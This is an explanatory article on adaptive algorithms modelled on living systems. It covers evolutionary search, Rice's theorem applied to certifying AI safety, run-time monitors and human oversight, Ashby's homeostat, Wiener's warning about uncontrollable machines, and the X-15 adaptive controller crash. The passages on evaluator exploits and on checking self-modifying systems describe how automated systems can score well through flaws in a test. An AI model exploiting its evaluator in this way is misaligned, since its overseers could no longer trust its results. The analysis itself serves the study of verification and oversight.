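# Adaptive algorithms modelled on living systems: how they work and how they can be checked

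## What adaptive algorithms are and what makes them hard to predict

An adaptive algorithm changes its own parameters, rules or candidate solutions in response to feedback, which is a measurement of its results that affects what it does next. A thermostat is adaptive if it records how long the house takes to warm up and adjusts its start time to suit. An ordinary thermostat switches the heater in response to the temperature, but its rule stays as the manufacturer set it.

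Adaptive algorithms imitate living things in three main ways. Some learn from consequences, as animals do, by measuring an error and correcting their own settings. Genetic algorithms and their relatives imitate the evolution of species by breeding and selecting candidate solutions. Ant and particle methods are modelled on insect colonies and flocks, which coordinate without a leader. In these methods, many simple units follow local rules, and the useful result arises from their interaction. In all three cases, the designer specifies how the system changes and how success is measured, but not the result, which the designer often cannot predict. Anyone who has to approve or rely on such a system therefore needs to know what they can check.

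Of the processes borrowed from living systems, evolution is the easiest to write as an algorithm. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) name its ingredients as replication, variation and selection, none of which depends on DNA or any other particular material. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means altering the copy at random. Selection usually relies on a fitness function, an automatic score that decides which candidates stay. The program or test that computes the score is called the evaluator. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describes a typical algorithm, which generates some random candidates (the population), scores them, selects some and varies those to make new ones, then repeats the scoring, selection and variation until a stopping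 rule applies. Variation can be mutation, a random change to one candidate, or crossover, which mixes parts of two.

### A five-bit example

The smallest useful case has a population of one. Researchers call it the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, for one parent and one child, and *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) sets out its steps. Start with a random string of n bits. Copy it, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n. If the child scores no worse than the parent, the child takes the parent's place; otherwise the parent stays. Repeat. The score in this example is simply the number of ones, a test problem that researchers call OneMax. With five bits, each bit has a one-in-five chance of flipping, and a run might go like this:

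| Step | Parent (score) | Bits that flip | Child (score) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001 (2) | third | 01101 (3) | child replaces parent |
| 2 | 01101 (3) | second and fourth | 00111 (3) | child replaces parent, being no worse |
| 3 | 00111 (3) | fifth | 00110 (2) | parent stays |
| 4 | 00111 (3) | first and second | 11111 (5) | child replaces parent; no better string exists |

The string 11111 does not appear anywhere in the procedure. Step 2 brought no improvement, but it moved the search to a different string, from which different improvements were within reach. Step 4 was lucky, because the chance that exactly those two bits flip and the other three don't is (1/5)² × (4/5)³, about 2%. In roughly a third of all steps, no bit flips at all. A second run from the same start would almost certainly take another route.

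Although nobody can predict the exact steps of a run without the random numbers, it is possible to estimate roughly how long a run will take on average. When s bits are still wrong, the chance that a step corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. From this, *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives an expected running time of order n log n. For five bits, the same argument gives an average of fewer than 28 steps, even starting from 00000. Such simple estimates are rarely possible for real problems.

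### Where the unpredictability comes from

Chance is the obvious source of unpredictability in the example, and the easiest to handle. Computers normally produce random draws with a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic formula whose output looks random. Using the same starting value, called the seed, repeats the run. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) illustrates how seeds can help and mislead with a program that steps up or down at random. A researcher who kept the seed can replay a puzzling run and inspect every step. But seed 439 happens to produce ten upward steps in a row, and someone who saw only that run would badly misread the program, so conclusions need to be based on runs with many seeds.

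Keeping the seed also may not be enough to reproduce a run. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used random-number generators across four Python libraries in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*. One of them, the Mersenne Twister, needs 624 integers and an index to describe its internal state, far more than a simple seed can hold. Copying the full state did not always work either, because the PyTorch library's version of the other generator, Philox, differs from the original algorithm in ways that prevent an exact match. A usable record of a run therefore has to include the software as well as the seed.

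Large language models (LLMs), the systems that now dominate AI, are unpredictable in a subtler way. An LLM is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical weights, that produces text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next fragment and using them to pick one at random. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions whose results become its next inputs. Even when the random picking is switched off and the model always takes the likeliest fragment, online services still give varying answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to the load on the server. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The number of requests the server processes together affects the order, and a user can't control that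 number. The server would return the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests.

Algorithms can be hard to predict even when they involve no chance. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway devised in 1970, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence* that for some starting patterns the only apparent way to learn the thousandth step is to go through the 999 before it. Langton's ant follows simpler rules. It walks on a grid, turns right on black squares and left on white ones, and switches the colour of each square as it leaves. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then it starts repeating a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line, and nobody has proved why.

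This is called computational irreducibility, meaning that no method reaches step n without passing through something close to all the earlier steps. Zwirn concedes that a rigorous proof is still missing for the ant and other common examples, so "no known shortcut" is the safer wording. A system with irreducible details can still have a predictable outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser versions of one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, which reproduced the large-scale behaviour while ignoring the small. Some of these were easy to predict even where the original was not. The running time of the five-bit search is a roughly similar case of a predictable outline.

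Another problem arises when the score differs from the real aim, and it can occur even if the algorithm works perfectly. OneMax doesn't show this problem, because the number of ones is the aim by definition. Lehman and colleagues describe a more typical case, in which an engineer wants a robot to walk and scores each candidate by how far the robot gets before it falls. Distance is a sensible stand-in for walking, but a candidate could also cover distance by hurling the robot forward. That candidate would be an evaluator exploit, meaning that it scores well through a flaw in the test rather than by doing the intended task. Surprising designs of this kind evolve often enough to fill collections.

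For this reason, engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its stated specification, from validation, which shows that the specification captures what people want in use. If the specification covers only distance, the hurled robot passes verification but fails validation, and a more rigorous proof against the same specification would not reveal the fault.

Finally, the world can change after release. A controller that learned on dry ground may later be used on ice, or spammers may work out how a filter sorts their messages. Some systems finish adapting before release (frozen adaptation), so they stay the same while their surroundings change. Others keep adapting in use (continuing adaptation). Their later behaviour depends on experience that did not exist during testing, and their own actions may alter the environment they learn from.

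### Rice's theorem

Even if the random draws are recorded, the specification is right and the environment doesn't change, there is a limit to what one program can check about all others. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so it is easy to check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever deletes a file.

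The obstacle is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper who must keep programs from opening a safe. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs it and opens the safe if it stops. The new program is harmless exactly when the original never stops. A gatekeeper who could always tell harmless programs from harmful ones could therefore solve the halting problem.

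A program can be short and easy to read but still hard to predict. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unresolved, is that no such number exists, and mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program would therefore pass any test of practical length, but to certify it, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. A gatekeeper who keeps watching a program will eventually see it open the safe if it ever does, but cannot rule out that a program that has not yet opened the safe will do so later.

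All of this applies to a universal checker, one that must work for every program. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, it can be proved in one line that a program never opens the safe if it has no instruction for opening it and no means of acquiring one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that designers should build systems from parts and operations that already come with proofs, instead of trying to certify an arbitrary system afterwards.

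The theorem doesn't apply to bounded programs either, but checking them can take a lot of computation. A function of five bits has 32 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. Melo and colleagues note that a neural network with a fixed input length of L bits can also be checked in principle by trying all 2^L inputs, but at 100 bits that is already about 10³⁰ cases. With a time limit, such as whether a program opens the safe within an hour, we can find the answer by running the program for that long somewhere it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much quicker than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer, and a gatekeeper who rejects every program the checker cannot clear will reject some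 harmless ones.

A single answer from a language model ends because the model's operators cap its length. Melo and colleagues warn that when an agent runs the model in a loop, nothing guarantees that the whole process will end, and a check designed for one answer does not cover the sequence. They propose a counter that forces the loop to stop.

In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, a short test usually gave the right result, and the hard cases were mostly ones built to be hard. That is reassuring about random programs, but evolved programs are not a random sample. A search that keeps every program that passes a test will also keep those that pass for the wrong reason. How closely these resemble the cases built to be hard probably depends on the quality of the evaluator.

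### What there is to check

A checker can examine the finished product, the search that produced it, or a system that keeps changing, and showing that one is sound does not show that the others are. In the five-bit case, the finished product is the string 11111, and counting its ones is enough to check it, however it was produced. Checking the search means asking whether the mutation rate is correct, whether the comparison keeps the right candidate, and whether results hold up across many random seeds. A sound search can still produce a poor result in an unlucky run, and a faulty one can produce a good result by chance.

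A system that keeps changing is harder to check, because today's tests describe only today's version. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to this case. According to the paper, no general procedure can determine whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself, so an algorithm can give lasting certification only to systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. That seems right for a checker that must handle arbitrary programs making arbitrary changes, but it goes too far for designs that restrict the changes. For example, we don't know which strings the five-bit search will visit next, but we can prove in advance that its score will never fall as long as the scoring rule stays the same, because the acceptance rule rejects any change that would lower it.

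Restricting the outputs is another way to get a guarantee that still holds after an algorithm changes. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that examines each output of a network and substitutes a safe default for any it rejects. This is a simple run-time monitor, a checked component that observes a complex one in operation and can override it. The guarantee holds however the network changes, provided that the network always returns an answer and that someone can specify which outputs are acceptable. Often nobody can specify this completely, and much then depends on oversight, the ability of people to understand, limit, correct or stop a system. Oversight requires people who can recognise that something has gone wrong while there is still time to act, but it doesn't require a theorem about every future version.

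## Machines that correct themselves, 1940s to 1960s

Adaptive machines grew out of negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between what it is doing and what it should be doing, and acts to reduce it. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener used the idea to explain thermostats, the governors that regulate steam engines, and a person reaching for a pencil.

Feedback can also increase an error. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course, and at each step its steering corrects by the last measured error multiplied by a fixed number, which engineers call the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees and then 2.5. With a gain of 1.5, the ship swings 5 degrees past its course but still settles on it. With a gain of 2, it keeps swinging between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, and above 2 the swings grow. Wiener and his colleagues saw a parallel in patients with damage to the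 cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they reach for something.

If the ship takes on cargo and responds differently to the rudder, the old gain may be wrong, and an adaptive machine has to find a new one itself.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s, W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at a mental hospital in Gloucester, England, built a self-correcting machine he called the homeostat. Time's *The Thinking Machine* said it looked like four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby thought it was the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain.

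Each of the homeostat's four units carried a pivoted magnet and sent out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The currents ran to the other three units and pushed their magnets, which in turn changed the currents those units sent out. Each connection had one setting for the direction in which the current pushed and another for the fraction of the current that got through. Some combinations of settings returned a disturbed magnet to the centre, while others made all four magnets move further and further from it.

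Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, explains how the machine dealt with a runaway:

1. While every magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, the settings do not change.
2. When a magnet passes that limit, a relay closes and a rotary switch on its unit steps to its next position, which brings in a new set of values. Ashby had taken these values from a published table of random numbers.
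3. If the magnet is still beyond the limit two or three seconds later, the switch steps again.
4. When the magnets come back, the relay opens and the machine keeps whatever settings it has.

Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together offered 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. In one test on a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the machine went through three useless settings before the fourth one held. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The machine became unstable, searched for new settings, and settled. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

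An aircraft's automatic pilot, which uses ordinary feedback, cannot change its own connections. If a mechanic connects it to the control surfaces the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the aircraft crashes. Ashby argued that a homeostat in the same position would increase the roll only until it passed a limit, and would then try other connections. Nobody needs to know in advance which connection it will settle on, and anyone can easily check the result afterwards by pushing a magnet and watching whether it comes back.

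That check covers only the conditions at the time. Ashby pointed out that the machine can avoid harm only if it crosses one of its limits first. If one particular position of the magnets released a powerful spring, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. It also had no memory, so after adapting to one environment and then another, it had to adapt to the first all over again when it came back.

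Ashby thought search time was the most serious difficulty, since "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure." Suppose a random setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding one that suits a single environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

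The same arithmetic applies to the number of coupled parts. Ashby compared three arrangements of N parts, where each part has a chance p of becoming stable in any second. The times below are for N = 20 and p = 1/10.

| Arrangement | Ashby's estimate | Time for twenty parts |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must become stable at the same moment | 1/pᴺ | 10²⁰ seconds, or about 3 trillion years |
| Parts settle one after another, and each stays settled | N/p | 200 seconds |
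| Parts settle independently, and each stays settled | of the order of 1/p | roughly half a minute |

A search takes less time if it keeps partial successes. The five-bit search in the previous section does this, since it never accepts a string with fewer ones. With 100 bits, redrawing the whole string at random would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average, while the search that keeps its gains needs fewer than 1,500. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system, such as a brain, must consist of partly independent parts, so that learning one thing does not undo another.

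### Turing's child machine and Michie's matchboxes

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing mentioned an evolutionary search that would look for good combinations of genes, with survival as the test. Researchers turned this idea into working methods in the 1960s. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The machine's initial structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

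Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who programs a calculation, by contrast, normally wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, showed in 1961 that learning from reward needs no computer. His machine, MENACE, played noughts and crosses with about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face when it moved first, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. To play, Michie found the box for the current position, shook it and drew a bead at random. He rewarded a win by returning each drawn bead to its box with three more of the same colour, and a draw by returning each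 with one more. He punished a loss by keeping the drawn beads.

The opening box started with four beads for each of the three distinct first moves. If MENACE opened in the centre, the box changed like this:

| | Corner | Side | Centre | Chance of opening in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| After a win | 4 | 4 | 7 | 47% |
| After a draw | 4 | 4 | 5 | 38% |
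| After a loss | 4 | 4 | 3 | 27% |

A loss does not show which move was the mistake, so MENACE penalised every move it had made, even a sound opening followed by a blunder. Michie reduced the effect on early moves by putting fewer beads in the boxes for later ones, with only one of each colour for the machine's fourth move. A single loss could therefore rule out a late move, while an opening could survive several losses.

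The usual mathematical treatment of this problem came later, in the temporal-difference methods that Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the error, the difference between the learner's earlier estimate and its updated one. The learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a player rates a position at 0.5, makes a move that brings no immediate reward, and rates the new position at 0.8. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the first rating rises to 0.53. The player therefore learns before the game ends, and a blunder near the end mostly lowers the ratings of the positions close to it,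 at least at first.

Anyone could open MENACE's boxes, count the beads and work out the exact chance of every move, so the teacher's ignorance that Turing described was not yet a problem. This was possible because the game was small. A learner with millions of adjustable numbers can be just as open to inspection, but its teacher may still be unable to say what it will do.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

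Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a learning program for checkers (draughts) that adjusted how it scored positions, partly by comparing each score with what it found by looking several moves ahead. He reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could become a better player than the person who wrote it.

Wiener used that program as evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960). He argued that building a machine does not guarantee that people can always control it. A machine may work so much faster than its operators that by the time they understand what it is doing and decide to stop it, the damage is done. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. If people cannot easily interrupt a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In today's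 terms, he was asking for validation as well as an effective way to stop the machine.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, a machine's output therefore contains only what people put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions.

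Samuel was right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on their having one. A programmer may be unable to foresee a result even when it follows strictly from the rules. Samuel, for example, could not have written down his own program's better moves. The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in also leaves out the machine's surroundings. The glass fibre was not part of Ashby's design for the homeostat, yet the settings the machine kept depended on it. Samuel's point is more useful as a statement that the people who write the rules are responsible for what follows from them.

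### Controllers that adjust their own gain

Aircraft gave engineers a practical reason to build adaptive machines. The same movement of a control surface has a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space, so a gain that suits one altitude can be useless or dangerous at another. In the late 1950s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed comparing the aircraft with a model of how it ought to respond, and adjusting the controller to shrink the difference. Their method became known as the MIT rule:

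dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the setting that the controller can change, e is the actual response minus the desired one, and ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which e changes as θ increases. The rule moves θ in whichever direction makes e² smaller, and γ sets the speed of adaptation.

A simplified version in discrete steps shows the rule's appeal and its flaw. An aircraft should turn at 1 degree per second for each unit of stick movement. With the stick at one unit and the controller's setting θ at 1, it turns at 2 degrees per second, so θ should be 0.5. The controller has no value for how strongly the aircraft responds, so a common shortcut is to use the desired response in place of ∂e/∂θ. At each step, the controller subtracts 0.2 × error × desired response from θ. After one step, θ is 0.8 and the error has dropped from 1 to 0.6. After two steps, θ is 0.68 and the error is 0.36.

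Now the pilot moves the stick three units instead of one. The error goes from about 1.1 to −2.8 and then to 7.3, and keeps growing. The aircraft and the rule are the same, but the larger command makes each correction larger, so the corrections overshoot. The continuous form of the rule can have a similar problem when the aircraft responds with a delay, as all real aircraft do. Designers later developed controllers that they could prove were stable.

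### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the United States flew from 1959 to 1968, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet. The third of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. It too compared the aircraft with a model, but it needed no estimate of ∂e/∂θ. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. The ship in the earlier example reaches the same verge of instability when it starts to swing for ever. The aircraft's oscillation appears at a lower gain in dense air than in thin air, so the controller could adapt without measuring the air.

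Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 paper, write the test as

y = |filtered output| − k

where the filter passes only frequencies close to that of the expected oscillation, and k is the largest oscillation allowed. If y is positive, the gain comes down, and if it is negative the gain goes up.

The system flew 65 times and had only two persistent failures. Pilots liked it most outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, when it damped out swings earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. In a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable even after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not have flown it unaided. At lower altitudes, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems.

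The X-15's adaptive controller had two weaknesses, both in how it recognised oscillation. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, an early account from NASA's flight research centre, explain that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some of the frequencies that the controller's filter lets through. The controller then cut its gain when nothing was wrong. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so that the gain kept rising past the safe level. The control surfaces would then swing back and forth as fast as their motors could drive them, in a self-sustaining oscillation that engineers call a limit cycle. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so a limit cycle in one could leave the surfaces unable to control the other. NASA records two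 flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

Pilots could also end up working against the automation even when the gain had no fault. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) re-examines a 1962 flight in which Neil Armstrong strayed far from his planned course during re-entry. He was trying to push the nose down, but an automatic mode opposed him by holding the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

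### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on 15 November 1967 with several experiments on board. One was a probe on the right wing, driven by a commercial motor that had worked without trouble at lower altitudes. Nobody had tested the motor for the thin air higher up. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

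A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them. The noise also reached the MH-96, which repeatedly cut its gain.

That would hardly have mattered in dense air. At high altitude, the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters, which the MH-96 switched on and off according to its own gain. A high gain normally meant that the air was too thin for the control surfaces. Thompson and Welsh report that the thrusters came on when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and went off when it fell to 60%. Because noise held the gain down, they were off for nearly all of the unpowered flight above the atmosphere, and no instrument showed Adams this. The designers had earlier added a filter to prevent a similar problem, in which sharp stick movements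 lowered the gain and switched the thrusters off.

The aircraft began to drift to the right. Adams eventually switched to a separate manual thruster control, but he apparently misread his main attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further off course. A ground controller told him he was in "real good shape." Soon afterwards the X-15 was flying sideways and went into a spin.

Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and about half a minute later the aircraft came out of it, upside down and diving. The gain had climbed to its maximum during the spin, because the large motions and commands hid the signals that would normally have lowered it. The air was thickening quickly, so the gain needed to come down. At 10:34:37, the tail surfaces went into a limit cycle, swinging at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, which kept the controller from reducing the gain. Adams could have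 lowered it by hand, but he had no indication that it was too high, and the aircraft was shaking violently. It broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, and he was killed.

### Two readings of the controller's part

Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in a simulation. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-side control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell into a spin, with a limit cycle in the controller's gain. Unlike in Adams's flight, the planned wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within the specified angles and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the fault took the aircraft too far from the conditions the controller was designed for. The simulated aircraft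 survived the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, and they claim that such a controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely.

The simulation shows that an MH-96 could cause a crash in this way, but it is weaker evidence that this one did. The 80% loss is an assumption, and nothing in Thompson and Welsh's account of the flight data suggests that one surface lost most of its effect. They describe noise acting on the gain, and later both surfaces moving together at full speed. Dydek and colleagues worked from a reconstruction based on the radio transcript, and their model replaced the pilot with an automatic loop. It could not reproduce a misread display, so the claim about every flight goes too far. In their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they are more careful and ask how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to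 the crash.

NASA returned to the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues. In a related paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi combined reconstructed flight data with simulation and traced the loss of control to failures in the electrical supply, the controller and the instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues name the untested motor as the underlying cause. They give the immediate cause as the failure of both the aircraft's design and the ground controllers to alert Adams. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because it was known to go into limit cycles near maximum gain and because its design let an internal fault interfere with the pilot's control. They also hold that the limit cycle produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, and that the limit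 cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, as he was supposed to.

This reading fits the flight record better, and it gives the controller two separate roles. Its lowered gain disabled the thrusters without warning early in the flight, and its raised gain later broke up the aircraft just after it had come out of a spin. In between, people on the ground had enough information to call off the experiments, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so could very likely have saved the flight.

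In the reanalysis, Orr's team studied the limit cycle using describing functions, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century. Engineers replace a part that behaves irregularly, such as a motor at its speed limit, with an approximate gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. They then look for sizes at which the oscillation would keep itself going. Orr told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. Describing functions let engineers search directly, though only approximately, for dangerous conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

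The MH-96 had met its full performance specification in its acceptance tests. Thompson and Welsh wrote that it "functioned as designed" on the last flight too, but that it had not been designed for this combination of conditions and pilot response. Separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster motors, would have prevented the final oscillation, so they did not blame the crash on adaptation alone. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because its whole purpose was to cope with conditions that its designers had not foreseen.

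## Evolution as a search method, 1960s to 2000s

The homeostat and the MH-96 adjusted settings inside a machine that someone had already designed. An evolutionary search can vary the design itself, such as the shape of a nozzle or the instructions in a program. Several people came up with this idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s, for different purposes.

In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled the memory of an early computer in Princeton with numbers that copied themselves by simple rules, to see whether anything like biological evolution would follow. Alex Fraser, a geneticist in Australia, began simulating populations in 1957 to study how selection acts on genes that offspring tend to inherit together. In the statistician George Box's "evolutionary operation", also from 1957, factory staff made small planned changes to temperatures and other settings during normal production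 and kept what worked. Lawrence Fogel, in San Diego, hoped to produce artificial intelligence by evolving machines that predict what comes next. John Holland, in Ann Arbor, wanted a general model of adaptation in nature and in computers. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at the Technical University of Berlin, wanted to improve physical objects by experiment.

Three schools survived, which grew out of the work of Fogel, Holland and the Berlin students. According to Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, the schools had little contact with each other until the early 1990s, which is why they use different words for similar things.

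### Rechenberg's plate and Schwefel's nozzle

In the summer of 1964, Rechenberg put a folding plate in a wind tunnel. It had six strips joined by five hinges, and each hinge could lock in any of 51 positions, 2 degrees apart, giving 51⁵ (345,025,251) possible shapes. The plate started in an irregular zigzag, and the aim was to find the shape with the least drag (Rechenberg, 2000, *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation*). Everyone assumed this was a flat plate, so it would be obvious whether the method had worked.

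The students had tried adjusting one hinge at a time and following an estimate of the slope, the direction in which drag fell fastest. Both methods got stuck at an S-shaped fold. Small random changes to all the hinges got past it. As Beyer and Schwefel (2002) describe it in *Evolution strategies*, the procedure was the (1+1) scheme from the five-bit example, with hinge angles in place of bits. It suited the wind tunnel partly because turbulence made every measurement noisy. Estimating the slope depends on the size of small differences in drag, which noise easily obscures, while the (1+1) scheme requires only knowing which of two designs did better. That comparison will sometimes be wrong, but one wrong acceptance does little harm when many more trials follow.

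Later computer simulations of the experiment indicated that a flat plate, the supposed best shape, is not quite the best for linked strips. The plate was still a fair test of whether the search could escape the S-shaped fold, but not of whether it could find the true optimum.

Schwefel then took on a problem for which nobody had a usable model. He wanted to find the internal nozzle shape that would produce the most thrust from hot water that partly turns to steam as it flows through. He built each nozzle from conical segments 10 mm long. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes how he represented the shape as a list of numbers, which gave the diameter at each joint between segments and how many segments came before and after the narrowest point. Mutation changed the diameters in steps of 2 mm. It could also delete or duplicate a segment, so the number of variables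 evolved too.

The result was an oddly shaped nozzle that worked better than any other known for the purpose, and Beyer and Schwefel recall that it took a while for anyone to understand the flow inside it. Schwefel could measure the thrust without understanding the flow, and the measurement was good evidence of how well that nozzle worked under the conditions he tested. But without an explanation, he had little basis for predicting how it would perform at a different pressure or temperature.

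### The one-fifth rule

Fixed steps caused trouble early on. In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that a search on a simple ridge could stop at a point where all the neighbouring designs were worse, because the larger change it needed was very unlikely or impossible. The Berlin group therefore switched to continuous variables and drew the changes from a bell curve:

x′ = x + σz

Here x is the list of N design variables, z is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the step size.

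A constant σ doesn't work for long either. Beyer and Schwefel show a run that minimises the sum of the squares of ten variables, all starting at 10, with σ fixed at 1. The search improves quickly and then almost stops. With ten variables, a typical mutation has a length of about √10, or 3.2. From a point 1 unit from the optimum, a mutation of that length in any direction lands at least 2.2 units from the optimum. Very small mutations succeed about half the time on a smooth function, but each one gains almost nothing.

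Rechenberg (1973) wanted to show engineers, many of whom saw evolution as a wasteful game of chance, that it was a strategy comparable to mathematical optimisation. He called the useful range of step sizes the evolution window, and looked for a way to stay inside it using only what an experimenter can count. On a model problem shaped like a round bowl, progress was fastest when about 27% of mutations succeeded. On a very different problem, shaped like a narrow corridor, the best rate was 18.4%. Rechenberg chose a target success rate of one in five.

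To apply the rule, count the successes over a fixed number of mutations. If more than a fifth succeed, the steps are too cautious, so divide σ by a factor a, which is slightly less than 1. If fewer succeed, multiply σ by a. For problems with at least 30 variables, Beyer and Schwefel suggest counting over as many mutations as there are variables, and they cite Schwefel's recommendation that a should be at least 0.85. With 30 variables, a = 0.85 and a first step size of 1 mm, a run might go like this:

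| Mutations | Successes | Success rate | Step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 2 | 7% | 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 mm |
| 31–60 | 4 | 13% | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 mm |
| 61–90 | 6 | 20% | 0.72 mm, unchanged |
| 91–120 | 9 | 30% | 0.72 ÷ 0.85 = 0.85 mm |

Like the X-15's adaptive controller, the rule compares one measured signal with a preset target, and it has a similar weakness. The success rate is useful only if shorter steps make success more likely. On a sharp ridge, fewer than one direction in five may lead to an improvement, no matter how short the step is. The rule then keeps shrinking σ, and the search stalls before it reaches the optimum.

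### One generation of a genetic algorithm

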